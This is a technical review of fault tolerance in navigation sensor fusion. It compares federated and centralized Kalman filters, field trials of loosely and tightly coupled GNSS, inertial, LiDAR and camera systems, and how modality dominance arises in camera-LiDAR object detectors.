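Premise 2 is true of any fixed innovation test, because the threshold determines how slow a drift must be to stay under it. How much harm such a drift can do depends on what else the system compares. In the example, the error grew without limit with one sensor and a single-step test, but became detectable at 0.5 with a healthy sensor and a parallel estimate.

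Premise 3 holds only under certain conditions, the most important being when healthy measurements arrive. If a healthy sensor of variance 1 becomes available only after the 200 steps of drift, it reads 0 where the filter predicts 9.8. Its test statistic is about 77, so the filter rejects it and keeps using the faulty sensor. Had the healthy sensor been present from the start, it would have limited the drift and exposed the disagreement early. The premise describes a real danger for vehicles that depend on one sensor for long stretches, like the car in the junction example, and attackers can create this situation deliberately.

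Estimation theory does not support premise 4 as a general claim about tight coupling. Solution separation and the fallback filter of Liu and colleagues both fuse raw measurements and can still keep or restore an estimate that excludes the suspect sensor. Federated filters can also provide such an estimate. No architecture can reliably choose between two estimates when only two sensors can measure the disputed quantity. Premise 5 is outside estimation theory because it concerns the planner and controller.

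## Simulated faults in shared and separate navigation filters

In *Federated filter for fault-tolerant integrated navigation systems*, Carlson (1988) proposed the federated filter as a way to combine an aircraft's navigation sensors. Five years later, a researcher at the US Air Force Institute of Technology injected the same faults into a federated filter and into a single filter that took in every measurement. That experiment directly tests premises 3 and 4.

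### How a federated filter divides the work

The filter works in a cycle:

1. An inertial navigation system supplies a common reference for position, speed and orientation.
2. Each local filter combines that reference with the measurements of one sensor, such as a GPS receiver, and estimates the errors in the reference.
3. The master filter averages the local estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.
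4. In some versions, the master filter sends the combined estimate back to the local filters.

Step 3 is difficult because all the local estimates contain the same inertial information. Suppose the car from the junction example is at 100 metres. Its inertial prediction and its LiDAR both give 100, and its GNSS receiver gives 103, each with a variance of 2. A single filter averages the three and gets 101, with a variance of 0.67. If two local filters each use the full prediction, the GNSS filter gets 101.5 and the LiDAR filter gets 100. Their average is 100.75, with a variance of 0.5. This result is too close to the prediction and its variance is too low, because it counts the prediction twice.

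Carlson's solution divides the shared information among the local filters in fractions that add up to one. With two equal shares, each filter uses a variance of 4 for the prediction instead of 2. The GNSS filter then gets 102, the LiDAR filter gets 100, and the master filter gets 101 with a variance of 0.67, the same result as the single filter. The same rule applies to the uncertainty that accumulates between measurements.

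This division makes each local filter's innovation test less sensitive. In the single filter, the GNSS innovation should have a variance of 2 + 2 = 4, so a 95% test rejects errors above 3.9 metres. In the local filter, the variance is 4 + 2 = 6, and the test rejects only errors above 4.8 metres. The separate filters therefore accept slightly larger errors, although they contain them better.

Thomas Kerr, a navigation engineer, published a critique of Carlson's filter, to which Carlson replied in *Comments, with reply, on "Federated square root filter for decentralized parallel processes"* (1991). In *Extending Decentralized Kalman Filtering Results for Novel Real-Time Multisensor Image Fusion* (1996), Kerr derived another way to avoid double counting, which several other research groups had already used. Each local filter sends only the information that its latest measurement added, and the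 central processor adds these contributions to its own prediction. Kerr points out that if a sensor fails to report in time, the processor can add up the contributions that did arrive. This handles a dead sensor well, but a sensor with a silent fault still reports on time, so its faulty data enters the sum like any other contribution.

### Four reset modes

Federated filters differ in what the master filter sends back after each fusion. Lawrence's Air Force thesis, *Comparison of a Distributed Kalman Filter Versus a Centralized Kalman Filter* (1993), describes four modes. The last column of the table follows from the feedback in each mode.

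| Mode | What returns to the local filters | Where past information is kept | Can one sensor's error reach another's filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | The whole combined estimate | Local filters | Yes |
| Partial reset | Part of the combined estimate | Master and local filters | Yes |
| Zero reset | A command to discard their estimates | Master filter | No |
| No reset | Nothing | Local filters | No |

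In the car example, the LiDAR filter stays at 100 metres despite the 3-metre GNSS error if there is no reset. After a full reset, both local filters restart from 101 metres, and the next correct LiDAR reading appears to be 1 metre off. If the system resets at every step, the federated filter in this example gives the same estimates as the single filter.

The zero-reset mode also keeps the error out of the LiDAR filter, but the master filter retains any error it has accepted, and the local filters have no history to check new readings against. The no-reset mode avoids both problems, and Lawrence chose it for his fault tests because he considered it the most fault-tolerant.

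### A two-hour flight with injected faults

Lawrence simulated a 7,200-second flight by a military aircraft that included low-level flight over terrain, a climb to find a target by radar, and a bombing run. Besides its inertial system and a barometric altimeter, the aircraft had three navigation aids. Every 5 seconds, a GPS receiver measured the range to four satellites and how fast each range was changing. A synthetic aperture radar, which forms detailed images from the echoes it collects as the aircraft moves, measured velocity and the positions of landmarks every 100 seconds. Terrain-aided navigation compared the aircraft's height above the ground with a stored map every 10 seconds.

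The centralized filter estimated 29 quantities from all these measurements. The federated filter had local filters for GPS, radar and terrain, which estimated 21, 23 and 17 quantities, and a master filter that estimated 16. Lawrence notes that a filter's computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of quantities it estimates. By that rule, the federated design needs about 25% more computation in total, but its largest filter needs half as much as the centralized one, so the work could finish sooner on parallel processors.

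Lawrence averaged ten runs without faults and found the federated filter almost as accurate as the shared one, although its calculated uncertainty in horizontal position grew more after about 4,000 seconds, when the aircraft began to manoeuvre hard. Ten runs are few, and he compared the results largely by inspecting plots, so he could have missed a small difference. The result is still evidence against the assumption that separate filters must be much less accurate.

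He then looked for faults that were just large enough to detect. For GPS, he added a constant error of 0.5 feet (0.15 metres) per second to one satellite's range rate, from 1,000 to 3,500 seconds. An error of 1 foot per second had caused a much stronger reaction than he wanted, and 0.25 had been nearly undetectable. For the terrain sensor, he added 150 feet (46 metres) to the measured ground clearance, from 4,500 to 6,500 seconds. In a second test, he kept the terrain fault but replaced the constant GPS error with a ramp that grew from zero to twice the constant value and then disappeared abruptly.

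Lawrence also tried replacing a sensor's measurements with zeros. The innovations became so large that either design would have rejected them even with a limit of 50 standard deviations. He therefore concentrated on the smaller faults, where the choice of architecture could matter.

### Healthy sensors that looked faulty

To detect faults, Lawrence added up each sensor's innovation test statistic over a moving window. The windows covered 25 GPS updates, 5 radar updates and 15 terrain updates. The two designs produced very different alarms:

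| Sensor | Actual fault | Centralized filter | Federated filter, no reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | 1,000–3,500 s | Weak sign of a fault; an alarm at about 3,000 s only with a very low threshold | Almost the same |
| Radar | None | Clear false alarm after about 3,000 s | Normal |
| Terrain | 4,500–6,500 s | False alarm at about 2,000 s, stronger than the response to the real fault | Faint sign at 4,500 s, clearer when the fault ended |

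The centralized filter's behavior is an example of premise 3. The GPS error was small enough for the filter to accept, so it entered the shared estimate of the aircraft's motion, and correct radar and terrain measurements then disagreed with that estimate. Software that removed whichever sensor triggered the alarm would have removed the radar and the terrain sensor and kept the faulty GPS.

How far the error spread depended on which sensor was faulty. When the terrain sensor was faulty, the GPS innovations stayed normal even in the centralized filter, because the filter gave the far more accurate GPS much more weight. A shared filter is therefore most vulnerable to a fault in the sensor it relies on most. Designers cannot remove this weakness just by lowering that sensor's weight, because the filter would then be less accurate whenever the sensor was healthy.

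*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends tracking a moving average of each sensor's innovation test to detect slow degradation. Lawrence used a very similar test, but in the centralized filter it flagged healthy sensors as faulty.

### Isolation without early detection

The federated filter kept the GPS fault from corrupting the radar and terrain estimates, but it was no better at detecting the fault. The constant error caused a brief jump in the range-rate innovations, then the GPS filter adjusted its estimate and accepted the biased measurements as normal. Left uncorrected, an error of 0.5 feet per second would have added up to 1,250 feet over the 2,500 seconds of the fault. But the satellite's range measurements were still correct, and they differed from the filter's predictions by only about 20 feet (6 metres) in both designs.

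The ramp was harder to detect. Both designs followed it without the initial jump, much as the filter in the earlier drift example followed its sensor. The clearest disturbance in the range-rate innovations came when the fault ended, so a system that excluded the satellite in response would have done so just after it recovered. The range innovations moved slowly away from zero, but Lawrence concluded that neither design could detect the failure until the radar and terrain sensors disagreed with GPS.

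The advantage of the federated filter is that its radar and terrain filters still hold estimates free of GPS errors, so the master filter could compare all three filters and exclude GPS. Lawrence expected this to work only for large GPS errors, because the disagreement must exceed the normal errors of the less accurate sensors. He warned that a gradual GPS failure might never be detected. Part of this weakness comes from the sensors rather than the federated design, since no comparison can reliably reveal an error smaller than the uncertainty of the sensors used as a check.

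Recovery should also be easier with separate filters, because the master filter can compute a new estimate from the other channels as soon as the system identifies the faulty one. Lawrence argues that a centralized filter that has accepted the error can recover safely only by restarting. He did not simulate either recovery. A centralized filter that runs the parallel estimates used in solution separation would not need to restart.

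### The importance of feedback

The federated filter, unlike the centralized one, had separate local filters and sent nothing back to them. The full-reset mode helps to distinguish the effects of these two differences because it has separate filters but does send feedback to them. When Lawrence ran that mode, its results were "virtually indistinguishable" from those of the centralized filter, and the most accurate sensor dominated all the local filters.

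He looked at this mode only briefly while checking the software and did not inject faults into it. The conclusion that feedback would have spread the GPS fault therefore rests on the arithmetic and on later research. *Robust filtering algorithm based on time-varying noise* (2016) describes the same trade-off. Resets improve the local filters' estimates, but a fault in any subsystem then affects the healthy ones through the combined estimate. The paper proposes keeping the resets but reducing the share of information from a faulty local filter. This can limit the damage, but only if the system has some sign that the filter is faulty.

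Lawrence's experiment also doesn't cleanly compare tight and loose coupling, because his local GPS filter combined raw satellite ranges with inertial data, which is usually called tight coupling in satellite navigation. Only the connection between GPS, radar and terrain was loose. Within the GPS filter, the one bad satellite also disturbed the range-rate innovations of the three healthy ones.

Part of that disturbance came from the simulator processing measurements one at a time. It corrected the estimate after each measurement, so the bad range rate from the first satellite changed the predictions for the satellites that followed, by less each time. A filter that compared all the measurements with the same prediction before correcting the estimate would not have spread the error this way within a single update. It would still have carried the error into the next update through the shared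 state, so one-at-a-time processing cannot explain the whole difference between the two designs.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Lawrence used a simulator supplied by Integrity Systems, whose president was Carlson, and assumed that its sensor models and fusion method were correct. He tested only a few faults, none of them in the radar, and recorded the innovations from a single run for each test. Four satellites are just enough for a GPS receiver to calculate its position and clock error, so the receiver had no spare range measurement to help it detect a faulty one.

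### The inertial reference that every filter shares

All the local filters in Carlson's design depend on the same inertial system, which makes it a single point of failure. If one of its gyroscopes starts to drift, every local filter receives the faulty data at once, and separating GPS from radar does not prevent this.

The fault may still be detectable, because if all the local filters' innovations grow together, the most likely cause is the part they share. Lawrence suggests that an inertial fault could be easier to see in the master filter if that filter predicts the aircraft's motion without using the other sensors between fusion steps. He did not inject any inertial faults, so he could not test this. He also considered gradual inertial failures among the hardest to detect.

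Feedback can also reach the local filters indirectly, through the inertial system. In the general design Lawrence describes, the master filter corrects the inertial system, which is the reference for every local filter. If GPS dominates the combined estimate, those corrections carry GPS errors into the reference, even when the master filter sends nothing directly to the local filters. Lawrence's remedy is to run the inertial system and the local filters independently, so that a gradual fault in one sensor eventually shows up as a disagreement. The inertial system then drifts without correction, and the filters must keep track of its growing error.

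Another solution is to use several inertial units. *Data Fusion Algorithms for Multiple Inertial Measurement Units* compares three ways to do this in a pedestrian navigation system. The first combines the raw readings into those of one virtual unit and feeds them to an ordinary GPS-inertial filter. The second puts all the units into one large filter, which can also use their positions relative to each other. The third is a federated filter with a local filter for each unit. In the first design, a bad unit corrupts the virtual reading before it reaches the filter. In the third, the fault enters only one local filter, and it doesn't spread to the others if the master filter sends nothing back. Some drone autopilots also run parallel filters on separate inertial units.

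### Later designs and fault tests

Engineers still choose the no-reset mode for the reason Lawrence did. Caponio, Stano and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling, Positioning, and Deep Reinforcement Learning Path Tracking Control*, used it to make a small robotic car's position estimate more robust to sensor faults. One local filter used a model of the car's steering and tyre forces, and the other used measured accelerations. Combining them improved the position estimate on the real car, but with only two local filters, a disagreement does not show which one is wrong. Caponio and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation in which a federated filter with resets estimated a scaled car's position more accurately than a centralized filter. This result helps explain why designers still use resets despite the risk.

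*Enhancing integrated navigation system reliability and resilience by decentralized filtering* deals with the detection problem by giving every local filter its own fault test. The result changes that filter's weight in the combined estimate, so the system excludes a failed filter instead of searching for a failed sensor. The master filter uses covariance intersection, which avoids overconfidence even when the correlations between the local estimates' errors are unknown. This design makes isolation simpler, but a filter whose drift passes the local test keeps its full weight.

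A shared filter can also isolate some faults. On the simulated satellite of Chidambaram and colleagues, a separate gyroscope test isolated a short spike. In a related test, the filter left out the faulty gyroscopes and continued with the star tracker and magnetometer. This was possible because the filter predicted the satellite's rotation from the laws of motion and treated the gyroscopes as one more source of measurements. In Lawrence's aircraft, the inertial system was the reference, so the filters could not drop it as easily.

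Lawrence's centralized filter also tested each sensor separately, but it flagged the wrong ones. The type of fault probably explains the difference. The satellite's filter caught a sudden spike before using it, so the shared estimate stayed clean and the other sensors' readings still matched it. Lawrence's GPS error was small enough to enter the estimate undetected. Chidambaram and colleagues describe a federated filter as a way to isolate individual sensors' errors, but they did not test one, so their results do not show whether it would have handled the same faults better.

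Exchanging information does not always spread a fault either. *Distributed Observer-based Fault Detection over Intelligent Networked Multi-Vehicle Systems* (2026) simulated four automated vehicles that shared information while tracking the vehicles around them. After 15 seconds, one of the four began to receive measurements with an average error of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its innovations rose above the 95% detection threshold. Those of the other three stayed below it, so the fault caused no false alarms in them, although their estimates may still have shifted by an amount too small to trigger one.

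That error was large and began suddenly, whereas Lawrence chose errors close to the limit of detection. Doostmohammadian and colleagues warn that undetected local faults are the ones that can spread through a network and cause cascading failures. Both simulations are consistent with that warning. A slow drift in one of the networked vehicles would be a harder test of whether the others remain unaffected.

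## Field trials in which tight coupling proved more robust

Separate filters handled Lawrence's simulated faults better, but in most trials with real vehicles and robots, tightly coupled systems have stayed on course where loosely coupled ones drifted or lost track. Much of this advantage concerns premise 2, because a tightly coupled system can check each measurement before its error mixes with other data.

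### One reflected satellite signal

Buildings block and reflect satellite signals, and the reflections cause the largest measurement errors in cities, according to *Benefits of Combined GPS/GLONASS with Low-Cost MEMS IMUs for Vehicular Urban Navigation*. A reflected signal travels further, so the receiver measures too long a range.

A simplified case shows how the two designs handle this. A car drives along a straight street, and the system must find only the car's position along the street and the receiver's clock error, both in metres. (A real receiver has four unknowns, because position has three coordinates.) Two satellites lie ahead and two behind. Moving forward shortens the ranges ahead and lengthens those behind, while a clock error lengthens all four. Each range has a standard deviation of 2 metres. The system's prediction is exactly right, but a glass front adds 20 metres to the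 range of one satellite ahead.

In a loosely coupled system, the receiver fits the car's position and its own clock error to the four ranges. The ranges to the satellites ahead are on average 10 metres too long, so the best fit puts the car 5 metres too far back and the clock 5 metres out. The receiver calculates its uncertainty from the satellite geometry and the assumed noise, and reports a standard deviation of 1 metre. It could detect that the ranges disagree, but the two ranges ahead differ from the fit by 10 metres each, in opposite directions, so it can't identify which is wrong.

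Suppose the navigation filter's prediction has a standard deviation of 3 metres. The test statistic for the receiver's position is 25 / (9 + 1) = 2.5, which is below the threshold of 3.84, so the filter accepts the position and moves its estimate of the car's position back by 4.5 metres. If the standard deviation were 2 metres, the statistic would be 5 and the filter would reject the receiver's position, but it would also lose the three good ranges.

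A tightly coupled filter compares each range with its own prediction. If its estimate of the clock error has a standard deviation of 1 metre, each innovation should have a variance of 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. The squared innovation divided by this variance is 400 / 14, or about 29, for the reflected range and 0 for the other three, so the filter drops the reflected range and keeps the others. The prediction lets the filter identify the faulty range, which the receiver could not do alone, and the filter does not need the parallel estimates that solution separation requires.

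If a bridge hides every satellite but one, the receiver has one range for two unknowns and cannot compute a position, so a loosely coupled system gets no satellite data. A tightly coupled filter can still use the range, which cuts the standard deviation of the car's position from 3 metres to 1.8. In practice, tight coupling has this advantage when fewer than four satellites are visible. The threshold is a few satellites higher when the receiver combines several satellite systems. *PO-GVINS* (2025) describes how loosely coupled camera-inertial systems accumulate errors that the remaining satellites could have limited.

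A single range is also harder to check. If a reflection added 7 metres to it, the statistic would be 49 / 14 = 3.5, so the filter would accept the range. It would then move its estimate of the car's position back by 4.5 metres, the same distance as the loosely coupled filter did in the first case.

Designers also exclude suspect ranges, or give them less weight, before any such test. Falco, Pini and Marucco (2017), in *Loose and Tight GNSS/INS Integrations*, excluded satellites less than 10 degrees above the horizon and those with weak signals, then weighted the rest by elevation and signal strength. Liu and colleagues used a weighting formula that assigns a standard deviation of 0.6 metres to a range from a fairly strong signal (40 dB-Hz) and 1.9 metres to one from a weak signal (30 dB-Hz), so the weaker one counts a tenth as much. These rules help with faint reflections, but not with a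 strong reflection from a high satellite.

### Driving tests in three German cities

For *GNSS/Multi-Sensor Fusion Using Continuous-Time Factor Graph Optimization for Robust Localization* (2023), Zhang, Chen and colleagues drove a test car through Aachen, Düsseldorf and Cologne and along a high-speed track. They built a loosely coupled and a tightly coupled system on the same estimator, a factor graph, which finds the vehicle states that give the smallest total error across all recent measurements.

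The loosely coupled version used the position and velocity calculated by a low-cost receiver. The tightly coupled version used each satellite's range and the Doppler shift of its signal, which depends on how fast the car and satellite approach each other. Both used a robust cost function, which reduces the influence of measurements that lie far from the estimate. If the system assumes noise of 2 metres, a common form of this function gives a range that is 20 metres off about 1% of its usual weight. The loosely coupled version can apply this reduction only to the whole position, not to individual ranges.

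Zhang and colleagues ran both versions with satellite and inertial data alone, then added LiDAR to each and an optical speed sensor to the loosely coupled one. A high-grade receiver supplied the true position, but only where it had a fix accurate to about 5 centimetres. The table gives the mean horizontal error in metres, with the largest in brackets.

| Route | Share of route scored | Loose, satellite and inertial | Tight, satellite and inertial | Loose, with LiDAR and speed sensor | Tight, with LiDAR |
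|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aachen, 17 km | 52% | 0.73 (12.4) | 0.94 (5.9) | 0.77 (15.3) | 0.48 (1.6) |
| Düsseldorf, 5.25 km | 18% | 4.14 (19.5) | 1.12 (4.4) | 2.63 (9.4) | 1.07 (4.6) |
| Cologne, 0.81 km | 57% | 4.29 (23.7) | 0.73 (1.1) | 7.70 (17.5) | 0.40 (0.8) |
| Cologne, 1.45 km | 27% | 7.42 (33.4) | 0.93 (1.9) | 4.03 (20.4) | 0.26 (0.5) |
| High-speed track, 10.6 km | 78% | 1.35 (6.0) | 0.40 (2.3) | 3.14 (15.6) | 0.48 (3.1) |

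When both versions used only satellite and inertial data, the tightly coupled one had the smaller maximum error on every route and the smaller mean error on every route except Aachen, the least challenging of the city routes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that loose coupling is not a robust estimator where the receiver's stated uncertainties do not match its real errors.

The extra sensors raised the loosely coupled version's mean error on three routes, though only slightly in Aachen. On the short Cologne route, it rose from 4.29 to 7.70 metres. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the satellite receiver's height readings, which varied so much that the graph's position estimates for earlier LiDAR scans did not settle. This made the motion calculated from those scans wrong. The cascade in premise 3 therefore occurred in a loosely coupled system, because the graph passes its fused estimate back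 to the LiDAR processing and a satellite error could corrupt the output of a healthy LiDAR.

The low-cost receiver weakens the comparison, though, because it was a poor basis for any loosely coupled system. Its average error ranged from 0.6 to 3.6 metres horizontally but from 33 to 107 metres in three dimensions, depending on the route. If the raw ranges came from the better receiver, part of the gap is also due to hardware. Falco and colleagues had already criticised studies that compared ordinary loosely coupled systems with tightly coupled ones that used far more precise equipment.

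A separate test of solver settings on the Düsseldorf route reversed the result, with mean errors of 0.32 and 0.40 metres for the loosely coupled runs and 1.4 to 1.5 metres for the tightly coupled runs. The discussion of that test does not explain the reversal. A more accurate satellite position could explain it, because Zhang and colleagues note that loose coupling converges quickly and accurately when the receiver supplies a good position.

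The scoring also leaves out some of the worst errors. On the longer Cologne route, the tightly coupled version without LiDAR drifted by up to 25 metres where buildings corrupted the signals. Its largest error in the table is 1.9 metres, because the reference was precise enough for scoring on just 27% of that route. Adding LiDAR limited the drift, but some remained until good satellite data returned. Zhang and colleagues found that badly corrupted satellite data did more harm than a short loss of signal. Checking individual ranges therefore reduced the effect of reflections but did not eliminate it.

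Tight coupling adds a weakness because the receiver's clock error becomes part of the shared state. Where the short Cologne route passed under the central station's tracks, too few satellites remained to determine the clock error. Without LiDAR, the clock and position estimates drifted, and the clock estimate needed time to recover after the signals returned. LiDAR odometry, which measures motion by matching successive scans, kept the rest of the state stable.

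In *GVINS*, Cao, Lu and Shen (2021) found that the clocks in low-cost receivers drift at a steady rate. Their tightly coupled camera system therefore carries the clock estimate forward when the satellite signal drops out, and does not need to restart when the signal returns. In a 30-minute simulation without sensor faults, the system kept the smooth short-range motion estimates of a camera-inertial system but avoided its long-term drift. A loosely coupled system also limited the drift, but noisy satellite positions made its motion estimates much less smooth.

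### Three seconds of poor camera exposure

A system can run short of image features, just as it can run short of satellites. *Unified Multi-Modal Landmark Tracking for Tightly Coupled Lidar-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (Wisth, Camurri and colleagues, 2021) combines camera, LiDAR and inertial measurements in one factor graph. The camera contributes points that the system tracks from image to image, and the LiDAR contributes flat surfaces and straight edges.

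In one recording, a person carried the sensors from bright sunlight into shade. While the camera took about three seconds to adjust its exposure, the number of tracked points fell from around 30 to fewer than five, all in one corner of the image. Wisth and colleagues say that so few points would make an estimator unstable. Their shared graph combined the remaining points with the LiDAR surfaces and edges, and the estimate did not get worse. The system did not have to detect the problem or switch the camera off. With separate camera and LiDAR estimators, the designers would have needed to handle that case explicitly.

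Over that whole recording, the system's average position error was 0.43 metres for every 10 metres travelled. Without the camera it was 0.78 metres, so the camera helped despite the bad exposure. LeGO-LOAM, a loosely coupled LiDAR system, had an error of 12.32 metres. Wisth and colleagues attribute much of that gap to how their system corrects LiDAR scans for fast motion, so coupling alone does not explain it. On a calmer walk, LeGO-LOAM was slightly better, at 0.34 metres against 0.39.

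Another test used recordings from two walking robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition in underground exploration. The robots moved through dark corridors in an unfinished nuclear reactor. The tightly coupled system had errors of 0.14 and 0.12 metres per 10 metres, compared with 0.20 and 0.22 for LOAM, the LiDAR mapping software used in the competition. LOAM did not use the camera, so the difference in error reflects the extra sensor as well as the coupling.

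Merging the sensors also creates new dependencies. Wisth and colleagues' system takes the distance to each image point from the LiDAR where it can. If that distance changes by more than half a metre between frames, the system ignores it and uses the camera alone. This check would catch a sudden LiDAR error but not a constant one.

Cremona and colleagues tested a different part of tight coupling with a soybean-field robot. Their system takes in positions already computed by the GNSS receiver, so it cannot reject individual satellite ranges, and any benefit must come from optimising all the measurements together in one shared state. In two field recordings, its mean errors were 0.44 and 0.36 metres, compared with 1.08 and 5.58 metres for VINS-Fusion, a loosely coupled system with the same types of sensor.

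VINS-Fusion also did worse than the camera-inertial system that Cremona and colleagues had extended, which had errors of 0.64 and 0.43 metres without GNSS. VINS-Fusion did badly because it lost track of its motion in both recordings, among plants that all looked alike. Much of the tightly coupled system's advantage over VINS-Fusion may therefore come from better visual software. On six other recordings, with artificial noise in the GNSS positions, the tightly coupled system was more accurate on five and VINS-Fusion was slightly more accurate on one.

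### Hybrid designs and their failure rates

Han and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from work underground. They consider loose coupling more resilient and credit it with great success in the DARPA challenge. They also point out that constant fusion can hurt performance. In a dark place with plenty of solid geometry, a good LiDAR alone may do better than a LiDAR combined with a camera that is performing poorly.

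The hybrid system DAMS-LIO uses its second motion estimate only where the geometry is weak. LiDAR position estimates come from matching points to nearby surfaces, and each surface constrains the position only in the direction it faces. In a corridor, for example, 100 points might lie on the side walls and only two on the end wall. The side walls fix the robot's position across the corridor, but only the two end-wall points constrain its position along the corridor.

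The system detects this from a matrix that sums up how strongly the points constrain each direction. In the corridor, if position is the only unknown and all points have equal weight, the matrix's two eigenvalues, which measure that strength, are 100 across the corridor and 2 along it. If the smallest eigenvalue falls below a threshold, the system brings in the second estimate. The designer sets the threshold from experience and may need to adjust it for new surroundings. Some systems instead keep the LiDAR's correction in the strongly constrained directions and discard it in the weakly constrained ones.

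Han and colleagues compared six systems on seven recordings, four from the DARPA challenge and three from a ground robot. They cut the LiDAR's range in parts of the recordings to create difficult conditions. In gate03, a night recording, they limited the range to 5 metres for two periods totalling 20 seconds and removed the LiDAR data for 5 seconds.

| System | Design | Failures in 7 recordings | Mean error on gate03 (m) | Largest error on gate03 (m) |
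|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCUS | Loose; a camera-inertial estimate supplies the LiDAR's starting guess | 2 | 6.56 | 20.31 |
| LVI-SAM | Tight; camera, LiDAR and inertial | 0 | 9.06 | 22.93 |
| LIO-SAM | Tight; LiDAR and inertial | 2 | 3.30 | 12.27 |
| Fast-LIO2 | Tight; LiDAR and inertial | 1 | 2.93 | 8.37 |
| VINS-Mono | Tight; camera and inertial | 0 | 8.21 | 12.75 |
| DAMS-LIO | Hybrid; second estimate only when geometry is weak | 0 | 2.24 | 3.38 |

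The loosely coupled LOCUS failed twice, while the tightly coupled LVI-SAM, which also used a camera, never failed. These results don't support the claim that loose coupling is generally more resilient. However, LOCUS can choose among several sources for its starting guess, and here it had only the VINS-Mono estimate, so the test barely exercised that ability.

The gate03 results do support the warning about poor sensors. The camera worked badly at night, and LVI-SAM had about three times the mean error of the two tightly coupled systems without a camera. The hybrid did best. But on one DARPA recording where the LiDAR worked well, its selective fusion of a second estimate raised the mean error slightly, to 0.20 metres, compared with 0.14 for Fast-LIO2. Seven recordings are too few for a reliable failure rate, and the systems differ in much more than their coupling.

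LIO-SAM was also unreliable on the German roads, failing on three of the five routes, although its mean error of 0.74 metres in Düsseldorf was the lowest in the main comparison. It fuses LiDAR and inertial data tightly but adds a new state to its graph only when a LiDAR scan arrives, and it discards satellite positions that do not match the timing of a scan. When scan matching failed in a tunnel, the estimate diverged and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues blame the dependence on one primary sensor. Their own graph adds states at fixed times, whichever sensors are working, and did not fail on any route.

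Other hybrids run several estimators side by side. Zhang and colleagues describe one for construction robots that switches to a LiDAR-based graph when the GNSS receiver loses its signal. Super Odometry, a 2021 system, uses a separate graph for each type of sensor and sends the resulting motion estimates to a central graph built around the inertial sensor. Such designs can preserve the separate results that are missing according to premise 4, but Zhang and colleagues object that they are complex and need careful engineering. A central inertial sensor is also a single point of failure, as it was in Carlson's federated filter.

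### Poor data and wrong data

Most of these trials tested sensors that had lost information because of overexposed images, hidden satellites, repetitive crops or a shortened LiDAR range. Such losses often show up in quantities the system already calculates, such as the number of tracked points or visible satellites. A tightly coupled system also needs no special rule to handle them, because missing measurements contribute nothing and the system relies more on the remaining ones.

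Silent faults leave those quantities unchanged. If every LiDAR range were 5% too long, the corridor walls would still face the same way, and the matrix in DAMS-LIO would still give 100 and 2. In a room full of corners, the geometry would be strong in every direction, so the check would leave out the second motion estimate, the data that could reveal the error.

The trials included some wrong data by accident. Cremona and colleagues found a bias in their real GNSS positions, mainly in altitude, that their artificial noise had not reproduced. At high speed, motion distorted the LiDAR scans in the German tests, and adding LiDAR raised the tightly coupled system's mean error from 0.40 to 0.48 metres. Scan matching produced no estimate of its accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues set one by hand. They warn that such settings can be overconfident.

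Liu and colleagues tested the effect of overconfidence in satellite measurements on their tightly coupled GNSS-inertial system. The horizontal error of an ordinary Kalman filter barely changed when they assumed three times the usual measurement noise, but the filter diverged when they assumed half. An alternative filter, designed to limit the worst-case error, stayed accurate to 0.24 metres with the half-noise setting. The weakness therefore lay in the ordinary filter and its settings rather than in the use of raw ranges. They drove in the open and assumed the satellite data were free of faults, so their results do not show how either filter handles a faulty range.

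The ranges from several satellites can also be wrong at the same time. Suppose the glass front in the first example reflects the signals of both satellites ahead and adds 20 metres to each range. All four ranges then fit a car 10 metres too far back and a clock error equivalent to 10 metres, so the receiver still reports a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the error appears suddenly, a tightly coupled filter with a good prediction can reject both ranges. If it grows slowly, the prediction can drift with it, as it did with Lawrence's GPS fault. None of these field trials injected such a drift. Experiments with counterfeit satellite signals come closer to testing it, because an attacker can choose how fast the error grows.

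## Benchmarks of neural camera-LiDAR detectors when one sensor fails

Object detectors are easier to test for sensor faults than navigation systems because researchers can take recorded drives with labelled objects, delete or corrupt one sensor's data, and run the same detector again. Several leading detectors find almost nothing without LiDAR, even though their cameras still work. Newer detectors that also merge camera and LiDAR features avoid this, mainly because their designers trained and connected the networks differently.

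Most of these tests use nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam LiDAR. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), is averaged over ten object classes and four distance limits between 0.5 and 4 metres. A detection counts as correct if its distance from the labelled object is within the limit. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are mAP on the nuScenes validation scenes.

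### How a detector merges images and LiDAR points

A detector that joins image and LiDAR features on one bird's-eye-view grid must first assign the image features to cells. A network estimates the distance to each part of the image as a set of probabilities. If it gives 70% for 20 metres and 30% for 30 metres, the detector puts 70% of the feature's strength in the cell 20 metres away and 30% in the cell 30 metres away. The LiDAR points already have measured positions. The detector then stacks both sets of features in each cell and merges them into one shared set using convolution layers, which combine each cell with its neighbours.

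Two research groups published detectors of this kind under the name BEVFusion, and later papers call them BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-AD. Some designs also use the LiDAR to help place the image features, so a LiDAR fault can put healthy image features in the wrong cells before merging.

Other detectors, such as TransFusion and CMT, use object queries instead of stacking two grids. Each query stands for one possible object and gathers features from both sensors, so each detection still comes from a mixture of camera and LiDAR features.

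### Two ways for a fault to spread

A fault can spread while the car is driving, when corrupted features enter the shared grid and the convolution layers mix them with good ones. A LiDAR fault can also do damage if the network learned in training to rely mostly on LiDAR, because it may then be unable to use the camera features alone, even when they are intact. Researchers call this modality dominance.

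A very small model shows how dominance arises. Suppose a detector should output 1 when there is a car in a cell. A car produces a LiDAR feature of strength 3 and a camera feature of strength 1, and the detector computes:

output = a × LiDAR feature + b × camera feature

Training starts with both weights at zero. Each step changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error and the strength of its feature, so the LiDAR weight a grows three times as fast as the camera weight b. The error reaches zero when a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, with the LiDAR supplying 0.9 of the output and the camera 0.1. The camera could produce the full output alone with a weight of 1, but its weight stops growing once the error is zero. The output is therefore still 0.9 if the camera goes blank, but it drops to 0.1 if the LiDAR does, and the detector then misses a car that is visible in the camera image.

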